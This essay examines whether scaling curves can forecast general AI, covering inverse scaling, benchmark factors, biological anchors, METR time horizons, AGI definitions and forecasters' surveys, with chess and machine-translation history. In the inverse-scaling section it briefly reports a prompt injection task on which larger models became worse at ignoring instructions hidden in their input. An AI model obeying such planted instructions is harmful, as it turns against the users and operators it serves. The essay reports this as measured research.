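This forecast succeeded over three orders of magnitude, and it concerned a useful skill rather than loss. But the method needs an estimate of how often each small model solves a problem, so it covers only problems that every model in the comparison would solve at least once in many attempts. The forecast was therefore about models becoming more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. A projection to general intelligence also has to cover things that no present model can do.

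Other models have been harder to forecast over such distances. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict the known result of the largest model in the public Pythia family from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when those models used at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. When they all used less than that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

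On multiple-choice tests, part of the difficulty comes from the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40% and splits the remaining 60% among three wrong ones. If the split is even, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets 50%, the model answers incorrectly, although its probability for the right option is the same.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On one of these, a set of grade-school science questions called the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with the probabilities of the other options, only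 about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the share was lower still for accuracy.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test, because accuracy depends on which wrong option happens to be the strongest rival on each question. Switching to the Brier score, which Schaeffer had recommended a year earlier for making jumps disappear, left the scores almost as hard to predict, so even a smooth curve can be a poor guide to the next model's score.

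Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the relation between loss and task performance is regular enough to extrapolate. Using 46 tasks from an earlier study, they found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret or improved suddenly.

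The 39% figure counts only tasks with a clean trend. It leaves out tasks on which large models suddenly do much better, so scale can still help on tasks in the other 61%. Some irregularities also come from the experimental setup. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but it did show one in a set with a wider range of losses. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean line in another that used different answer choices.

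Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change how models compare. Researchers need a common text to compare models that have learned from different collections. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and the other did when they measured it on computer code. A supporter of the bridge premise therefore has to say which loss is supposed to track general ability, and why.

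### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The simplest version of the bridge premise, that lower loss brings better performance at everything, is false. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest with a top prize of $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested the 99 entries on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 operations, including private models that contestants couldn't try beforehand. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none was strong enough for a higher one.

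Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often. In another, the question redefines a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and the model has to use the new value. A third adds the word "not" to ordinary questions.

In the first two cases, better prediction plausibly causes the failure. A larger model has learned more thoroughly how sentences usually go and what π usually means, so it relies less on the instruction in the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues also proposed three other causes: imitating bad reasoning in the training text, doing an easier task that resembles the real one, and drawing the wrong lesson from the examples in the question.

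Some of the trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the eleven tasks. Its largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model previously tested in the contest. Performance still declined with size on four tasks, but it fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The researchers tentatively suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to be misled by the easier task, while large ones can ignore it. When they added a single worked example to the question, the four declining trends became flat or U-shaped.

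A task can remain unsolved even after larger models reverse a decline in performance. On several tasks, PaLM's largest version still did no better than its smallest, and on the negated questions even the best result was near chance. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task about judging whether a bet was wise, but McKenzie and colleagues show that it still corrected a spelling mistake it had been told to copy. On the contest's prompt injection task, where the model must ignore instructions hidden in its input, performance improved at first and then got worse as models grew.

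Contestants were searching for failures, so the eleven tasks are weak evidence of how common such failures are. They do show that even the direction of a trend can change with scale, so it isn't safe for critics to extrapolate a decline or for supporters to extrapolate a rise.

### One factor behind many tests

Scores on individual tasks are erratic, but the overall pattern is much more regular. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible.

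A single combination explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly to programming. Earlier studies found similar results, and in one of them a single factor explained 85% of the differences on two public leaderboards.

Within each family, the first component also rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute, but the same few components described all of them. Ruan and colleagues used these components, measured in models weaker than GPT-3.5, to predict GPT-4's scores on tests in which a model has to act over many steps. They also found that some abilities thought to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-curve, which can be seen using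 only small models.

A model that is better than another at answering science questions is probably also better at programming, even though nobody designed the two tests to agree. This is good evidence against the idea that each ability improves independently of the others. It also fits the loss curve's behavior, since both the loss and the common factor average over many particular skills.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies a related idea to leading models. It gives each model a single number for ability, A, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The expected score is

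1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never given the same test, and harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. But the units are arbitrary, and the formula doesn't specify what value would correspond to general intelligence.

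### What the factor leaves out

Different measures can share a common factor without a common underlying ability. In a group of children aged 5 to 18, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size all rise together because the older children are ahead on each. One factor will explain most of the variation, even though having larger feet doesn't improve a child's arithmetic. The models that Ruan and colleagues compared differed greatly in size and training, so their scores could rise together for a similar reason. A common factor is enough to forecast scores if developers keep building models as they have so far, but it gives less assurance about where that approach will lead.

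The analysis also can't detect an ability that no benchmark tests. Even adding a test that every model fails would change nothing, because the models' scores on it wouldn't differ. An ability that varies independently of the rest is nearly as easy to miss. If eight equally weighted tests all correlated with each other at about 0.77, the first component would explain 80% of the variance. With a ninth test that was uncorrelated with the other eight, it would still explain 71%.

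One ability that may be missing is adapting to a new kind of problem without human help. In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that scale has greatly widened the range of tasks a model covers, but has done less to remove the need for people to choose its prompts, data and training settings. He also wants general intelligence to include the ability to change one's own structure to suit the problem, and objects that a large transformer stays a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This requirement seems too strict, since people can learn new tasks without growing a different kind of brain. His point about human help is stronger, because work that people did beforehand usually counts toward a model's benchmark score.

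Benchmark scores can also rise because the training data resemble the tests. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. It had deliberately included some of the practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM-8K, and GPT-3.5 scored 57%. GSM-8K is also one of the benchmarks in Ruan and colleagues' analysis. If developers of stronger models also collect more material like the tests, all the scores will rise together, and part of the common factor will measure preparation for tests.

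Removing test questions that appeared in the training data is only a partial remedy. OpenAI scored GPT-4 on human exams with and without such questions and reported the lower score. But a model may still have seen close variants, and the exams are more alike than the jobs they select people for.

GPT-4's exam results were also more uneven than a single factor would suggest. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and the 89th on SAT mathematics, but below the 5th percentile in programming contests on Codeforces. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for younger high-school students, it came between the 6th and the 12th percentile. (People who enter competitions are better than average, which accounts for some of the gap.)

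Gaps like these can close. o3 scored 88% on the AIME, a harder competition than the AMC 10, which is far better than GPT-4's results would have suggested. But o3 also relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so its score is much better evidence for the weak claim than for the strong one.

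## Can general intelligence be given a place on the curve?

Anyone who says that scale will reach general intelligence should be able to say roughly where on the curve it lies. Forecasters have tried to place it by training compute, by loss and by test score. The best-known attempt bases its compute estimate on biology.

### The brain as a yardstick

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. A model is transformative if its copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on effects rather than abilities, but a model with general intelligence would presumably meet it. Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so she looked for biological quantities that might be close to the answer.

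Her main estimate starts from the speed of the human brain, which she put at about 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a model would need ten times as many. At about 30 operations per parameter per second, that implies a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, where α is about 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company.

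Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Because the formula multiplies by H, increasing H from 30 seconds to a year raises the compute about a millionfold. She therefore split this estimate into three and added three others. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations | Weight |
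|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | H of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with H in years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
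| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. By Gwern's formula, a model at the top of that range would have about a quarter the loss of one at the bottom.

Some of the anchors are very rough. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 operations per second, which is what 10^21 creatures with the nervous system of a nematode worm would perform. For the lifetime anchor, a billion seconds of brain activity gives only 10^24 operations. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had already read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. (GPT-4 passed the unadjusted figure in 2023.)

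She could partly test the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as big as a person's, so the anchor implied that a small, mouse-like model that could learn new video games as well as a person should have cost only about $2.25 million to train. Nobody had such a model, despite various attempts, and she counted this against the anchor.

She also ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if so little were enough for a transformative model, some company would have trained one. By the same reasoning, each larger training run since then that falls short makes the lowest estimates less likely, but such a failure can't show that the highest estimates are too low.

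To get dates, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output. She arrived at a 10% chance of a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

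The target premise enters through Cotra's 90% probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. She thought 75% was defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend less than 50%. One of her reasons was that machine learning had already done far better than evolution. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. This is a good reason to doubt that the evolution anchor is too low, but it is also the kind of inference from early successes that Bar-Hillel warned against. Cotra noted that it could fail if a suitable network existed but training always got stuck before finding it.

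### Twenty watts

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and had projected when supercomputers would be that fast. They reached that speed in 2008, so his hardware forecast was excellent. Strong AI did not follow, because he had misjudged the computing speed at which it would appear.

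Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power has a graph. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about energy to see that brains and chips use it in completely different ways. He argues that they must use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about how they use it.

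This is a strong objection to using any one anchor to place general intelligence on the curve. It doesn't imply that general intelligence is far away, and Yudkowsky is confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on less computation than the brain uses.

Defenders of the anchors can make the weaker claim that the forecast bounds the date rather than pinpointing it. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* draws this distinction. If training one enormous model would work by a certain date, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward, however differently it used computation. This is a reasonable way to read the forecast, but the date is a bound only if training the enormous model would work, which is what the target premise asserts.

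### What six years of data tested

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews which of Cotra's numbers held up. It relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment, which compared Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update with later data from Epoch AI. Both forecasts projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of compute. However, they projected that algorithmic efficiency would improve by only about 30% a year, and it tripled each year.

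Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match an early network called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She suspected that progress would be slower on a broad task that researchers couldn't optimize for directly, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. Alexander writes that later research found rates of progress that differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

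An error in the growth rate compounds quickly. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms to get about 11-fold. They round this down to 10 and warn that the true rate could be well above or below it.

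Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for AGI when Crox put in the newer numbers. Alexander takes this as a sign that the framework was sound, because the date matches what many people now expect, but that match is only agreement between forecasts. Since 2020 we have learned how fast developers move along the compute axis, but much less about where AGI lies on it.

The corrected numbers also support the strong claim less than they appear to, because a single fixed recipe gets no benefit from better algorithms. Actual compute grew about 3.6-fold a year (coincidentally the same number as the old forecast for effective compute). At that rate, a fixed recipe would still need about 22 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, almost half of the recent progress came from changing the recipe.

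Alexander thinks the evidence has also ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours. This conflates Cotra's H, which is how long training has to wait for useful feedback, with the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. Cotra allowed that models might learn to plan far ahead without many long training examples. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text can now work for hours, which, if anything, favours a short H.

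### From loss to length of text

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to place general intelligence on the curve without relying on biology. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If the model's writing were statistically identical to human writing, no judge could do better than chance, and the model's loss L would equal the irreducible loss E. Otherwise, L − E measures how much evidence an average token of human text gives that the model did not write it.

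This evidence adds up. After k tokens, the natural logarithm of the judge's odds has moved by about k × (L − E). A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. So the judge needs about

k = 2.2 × s / (L − E)

tokens. Here s is 1 for a perfect judge and higher for a human one, who misses some of the evidence.

Chinchilla's loss is 0.227 above the floor by Hoffmann's constants and 0.156 above it by the replication's. A perfect judge would therefore need 10 or 14 tokens, respectively, to tell Chinchilla's text from human text, which is about a sentence.

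The target is a model that can write an entire piece of important work, such as a 10,000-token scientific paper, that a judge can't distinguish from a person's. If the model's papers were noticeably worse than those of human scientists, the judge could tell them apart. So a model that meets the target must write papers about as good as the scientists' papers.

With s = 10, passing would require a loss within 0.0022 of the floor. Reaching that by enlarging Chinchilla's size and training text by the same factor would take about 10^37 operations by Hoffmann's constants and about 10^34 by the replication's. (The 10^35 operations that Patel's Skeptic gives for an AI that can write a scientific paper lie between the two.) So the choice of constants alone changes the required compute a thousandfold. The value of s matters even more. With a perfect judge, the required compute would be about 400,000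 times higher by the replication's constants and about 6 million times higher by Hoffmann's.

The method gives at most an upper bound, because fooling the judge is sufficient for doing the work but isn't necessary. A chess program can beat every human player and still be easy to tell apart from a human. A model that wrote excellent papers in an odd style would also fail the judge's test. Better training methods might also reach the same ability with far less compute.

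Even the upper bound assumes that the fitted curve holds for at least ten orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla and that enough training text can be supplied. With the more favourable constants, the model would need about 2 × 10^17 tokens, roughly 7,000 times as many as in the de-duplicated Common Crawl.

The loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If scientific papers make up 0.1% of the text, a model could average 0.0022 above the floor and still be as much as 2.2 above it on papers. A perfect judge would then need only a single token of a paper to tell the model's writing from a human's. And a model that passed the judge's test would only have matched the human authors.

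### From minutes to a working month

A third approach measures how long a task an AI system can complete. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues. They timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

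METR has since revised these figures. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

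An invented example shows why estimates become unreliable near the end of a task suite. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. If the model completes seven of the ten, its odds are 7 to 3, and its horizon, the task length at which its odds are even, is about 37 hours. With six successes the horizon would be 24 hours, and with eight it would be 64. A single task therefore shifts the estimate by 13 or 27 hours, and all three horizons are longer than any task that people have been timed on.

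People who extend the trend often aim for a working month, or about 167 hours. From 16 hours, that takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings:

| Doubling time | Days to a working month | Counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | about 300 | March 2027 |
| 122 days (about four months) | about 410 | June 2027 |
| 207 days (about seven months) | about 700 | April 2028 |

The dates are surprisingly close together, given that one doubling time is more than twice another. All of them could be too late, because 16 hours is only a lower bound. But they are dates for reaching a month-long horizon, and it takes a further argument to show that a model with such a horizon has general intelligence.

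One such argument starts from Richard Ngo's definition of a "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. On this view, general intelligence can be graded by the length of t, and a one-month AGI would already be enormously useful. Alexander adds that most human projects take less than a year, or can at least be divided into tasks that do. He reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI systems would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving themselves.

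These are reasonable grounds for choosing a month, but METR's measure falls short of Ngo's definition in two ways. It covers mainly software tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, not most cognitive tasks, and it requires only a 50% success rate. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the example above, a model with a horizon of 167 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 42 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 1.7 hours. An employee who failed at half of their month-long projects would soon lose the job, but a machine that could cheaply try again might still be valuable if someone could recognize the good results.

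How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR hired outside programmers to fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer a month might therefore take an experienced colleague only a few days.

The biggest difficulty for the strong claim is the horizontal axis. METR plots horizons against each model's release date. The models differ in architecture, training and the amount of reasoning they do before answering, so the curve describes the whole field rather than a single method. Alexander sees a kink in it around 2024, when developers began to let models use more compute while answering. The recipe changed at that point, though he doesn't think the change was big enough to count as a new paradigm.

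### A curve that reaches infinity

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, came with a forecasting model. In one variant of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling times form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes 122 days, all the doublings together take 122 / 0.1 = 1,220 days, and the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years.

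*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a writer known as titotal, argues that neither theory nor the past data gave much reason to choose a curve of this shape, and that the choice largely determined the result. In the calculation above, the starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. Models that could manage only 16 seconds of work would get there on the same day as models that could manage 16 hours. Measuring today's systems more accurately won't improve a forecast that barely depends on what they can do.

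There is a sensible argument for some acceleration. A person who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two might take more. If so, later doublings should be easier. But this doesn't justify a particular rate such as 10%, and the faster growth since 2024 could also be a one-time increase to a new, steady rate. Projected dates of this kind are worth little without a mechanism, as with Stine's speed curve, which reached infinite speed in 1982.

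### The target moves with the definition

Each of these attempts uses its own stand-in for general intelligence. People who disagree about what general intelligence is can accept the same curve and still place general intelligence at different points on it.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Two systems with the same test score can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice. This definition fits badly with a scaling curve, because developers move along the curve by giving a model more training data, which Chollet's measure counts against the model. Skill can therefore rise along the whole curve while intelligence, in Chollet's sense, stays the same.

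*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single target with a series of levels. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The paper classes ChatGPT and similar systems as emerging AGI, so by its definitions AI had reached only the lowest of these levels by 2023.

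*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% around the start of 2029. But both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. If that score stayed at zero, perfect scores on the other nine abilities would bring the total to only 90%. The total could therefore rise steadily without showing that a model still lacked one ability.

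Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to Sarma and colleagues, a large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap reflects deployment, since machines might be able to do a job long before employers replaced everyone who does it. But answers can shift by ten to fifteen years when only the framing changes and the definition stays the same. The estimates also change over time. Since a survey just one year earlier, the median for outperforming people at every task had moved 13 years closer, and the median for full automation had moved 48 years closer.

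In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is much harder to meet than one that asks for most occupations, because the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with strong track records. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so 2050 is not the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not.

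Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave much earlier dates. In late July 2026, their estimate was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A weakly general AI has to pass a few set tests, including a college admission exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" also has to pass a long Turing test with hostile judges and assemble a model car.

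The definitions don't fully explain why the institute's experts and the Metaculus forecasters are so far apart. The later Metaculus question requires physical skill, which the institute's definition leaves out, but the forecasters' date is still almost 18 years earlier than the experts'. The question requires a handful of specific achievements, whereas the institute's definition requires superiority in every non-physical profession, which may explain much of the gap. The rest is probably disagreement about the pace of progress. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating that pace.

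## What happened when one method was scaled up?

Computer chess had an agreed numerical target, which forecasts of general intelligence lack. Chess ratings put all players on one scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated roughly 2,800. A programmer who knew how a program's rating grew with its speed could estimate how much faster it had to become to reach that level.

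### Eight plies, then twelve

A classic chess program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth, measured in plies. One ply is one turn by one player. The program scores each position at that depth with a formula that counts pieces and other advantages. It then works back from those scores to the current position, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

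With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, eight plies lead to about 2.3 trillion positions. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of them. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than another move it has already examined, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies. In the best case, this reduces the eight-ply search to about 3 million positions. Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. At that speed, the pruned search would take 19 seconds and the full search 163 days.

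Pruning slows the exponential growth but doesn't end it. According to *a short history of computer chess*, searching one ply deeper still requires a computer about five times as fast. IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* reports that Belle looked four plies ahead at first and eight by 1978, when it won its first North American computer championship.

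In the late 1970s, Thompson also measured how much the extra depth improved Belle's play by running 20-game matches between copies of the program, with one copy searching a ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 of 20 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. Those scores correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points. Twenty games are too few to show that the gaps differ, since the first gap's one-standard-error range is about 155 to 360 points.

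A larger experiment covered depths from four to nine plies. At the shallower depths, each ply added about 250 rating points, or 100 points for every doubling of speed. The gains got smaller above a rating of 2,000. Thompson didn't test deeper searches, apparently because they took too long. But he calculated that a program looking 12 or 13 plies ahead would compete for the world title, a back-of-the-envelope estimate he later called "fake-y".

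In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many as Belle. Each extra ply requires 5 to 5.5 times the speed, so this increase adds a little over four plies to Belle's eight, for a total of about twelve, which makes Thompson's guess very good.

A straight line would have been a worse guide to the rating. A factor of 1,250 is just over ten doublings, worth about 1,030 points at the early rate. Thompson put Belle at about 2,300, so the line leads to 3,330, and a player that strong should have taken 95% of the points from Kasparov. Deep Blue took 58%, which fits a rating about 60 points above his. On that estimate each doubling had brought about 55 points, and some of those came from a better scoring formula and from selective searching rather than speed. (Six games are also thin evidence, and Kasparov had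 won the previous year's match 4–2.)

So the continuation premise failed in its strict form, but scale still reached the goal because it was close enough to reach even as the curve flattened. Dreyfus had expected little progress in chess because the number of possibilities grows exponentially, but hardware grew exponentially too. Simon and Newell were too optimistic. Their 1958 forecast had also given computers ten years to win the world championship, and it took 39.

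The points gained per ply also depend on the program. *Computer Chess Strength*, a discussion on a chess-programming forum, includes an estimate that later engines gain only about 50 points per ply, though they often need less than twice the time to search one ply deeper, because they search promising lines more deeply than others. A forum estimate is weak evidence, but it illustrates how changing the search method changes what a ply represents.

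Only people who wanted more than a strong chess player needed the bridge premise, since the rating already measures chess strength. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour, but Deep Blue did nothing except play chess.

Its method didn't carry over well even to Go, another board game with fixed rules. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so with ideal pruning, searching one ply deeper takes about 16 times the speed, and a 1,250-fold speedup adds between two and three plies. Nobody had a good formula for scoring Go positions, either. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 by combining search with neural networks trained to evaluate positions. A different method also did better in chess, where scaling had already reached its goal. In 2017 AlphaGo's successor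 AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions.

### Counting two trillion words

In 2005 Franz Och, a researcher at Google, showed a machine translation conference a chart of his system's quality against the amount of text it had learned from. The last bar represented more than a trillion words. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts, from one co-author's memory, that professors feared for their grant applications and doctoral students for their theses.

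Och had enlarged an n-gram model, which is a table of counts of word sequences. In the text "a rose is a rose", the word "a" occurs twice and is followed by "rose" both times, so the table gives "rose" a probability of 1 after "a". The word "rose" occurs twice and is followed by "is" once, so "is" has a probability of one half after "rose". Real n-gram models store sequences of up to about five words.

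Most five-word sequences never occur, however much text the program reads. A patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), also from Google, describes a crude remedy. If the program can't find a sequence, it drops the first word, looks for the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty such as 0.4. It repeats this until it finds a match.

The translation system combined this table with a second one, built from texts that people had already translated. To translate a French sentence into English, it multiplied the probability that someone would write a given English sentence by the probability that the French sentence would be its translation, and looked for the English sentence with the highest product. Translated texts are scarce, but any English text can improve the estimate of the first probability, which is why Google could enlarge the first table so quickly.

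Franz and Brants (2006) increased their training text by three orders of magnitude and concluded, in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, that "there's no data like more data". A year later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) reported training on up to 2 trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion distinct sequences in the table. As the text grew, "Stupid Backoff", the paper's method for handling missing sequences, approached the quality of a much more careful method, so with enough data the extra care made little difference.

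The resulting curve was regular, and Saphra and colleagues read it as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the text added about the same number of points of BLEU, a score that compares the word sequences in a machine translation with those in a human one. Later experiments with French and Chinese also found steady gains per doubling, though they were smaller when the test sentences came from a different field. The fit premise held for about a decade, and so did the continuation premise, as far as anyone measured.

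Then neural networks replaced the method. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish, starting with a thousandth of the available text and doubling the amount ten times. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores.

| Translated text used for training | Phrase counting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million words | 16.4 | 1.6 |
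| 24.1 million words | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million words | 28.4 | 31.1 |

Each of the last four doublings of the translated text added about 0.9 points to the older method's score and about 1.35 to the network's. At that rate, the older method would have needed between seven and eight times as much translated text to match the network's final score. Adding a language model built from another 2 billion words raised the older method's score to 30.4, still below the network's.

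The old method kept following its scaling curve. Someone who projected that curve in 2012 would have correctly predicted the next doubling, but not which systems people would use five years later.

Small experiments would have been misleading too. Trained on 0.4 million words, the network translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent Spanish that meant "a coordinating body for the announcement of free determination." A researcher with only that much text would have had good reason to give up on neural translation. Alternatives to today's language models are hard to judge by their early results for the same reason, whether or not they are promising.

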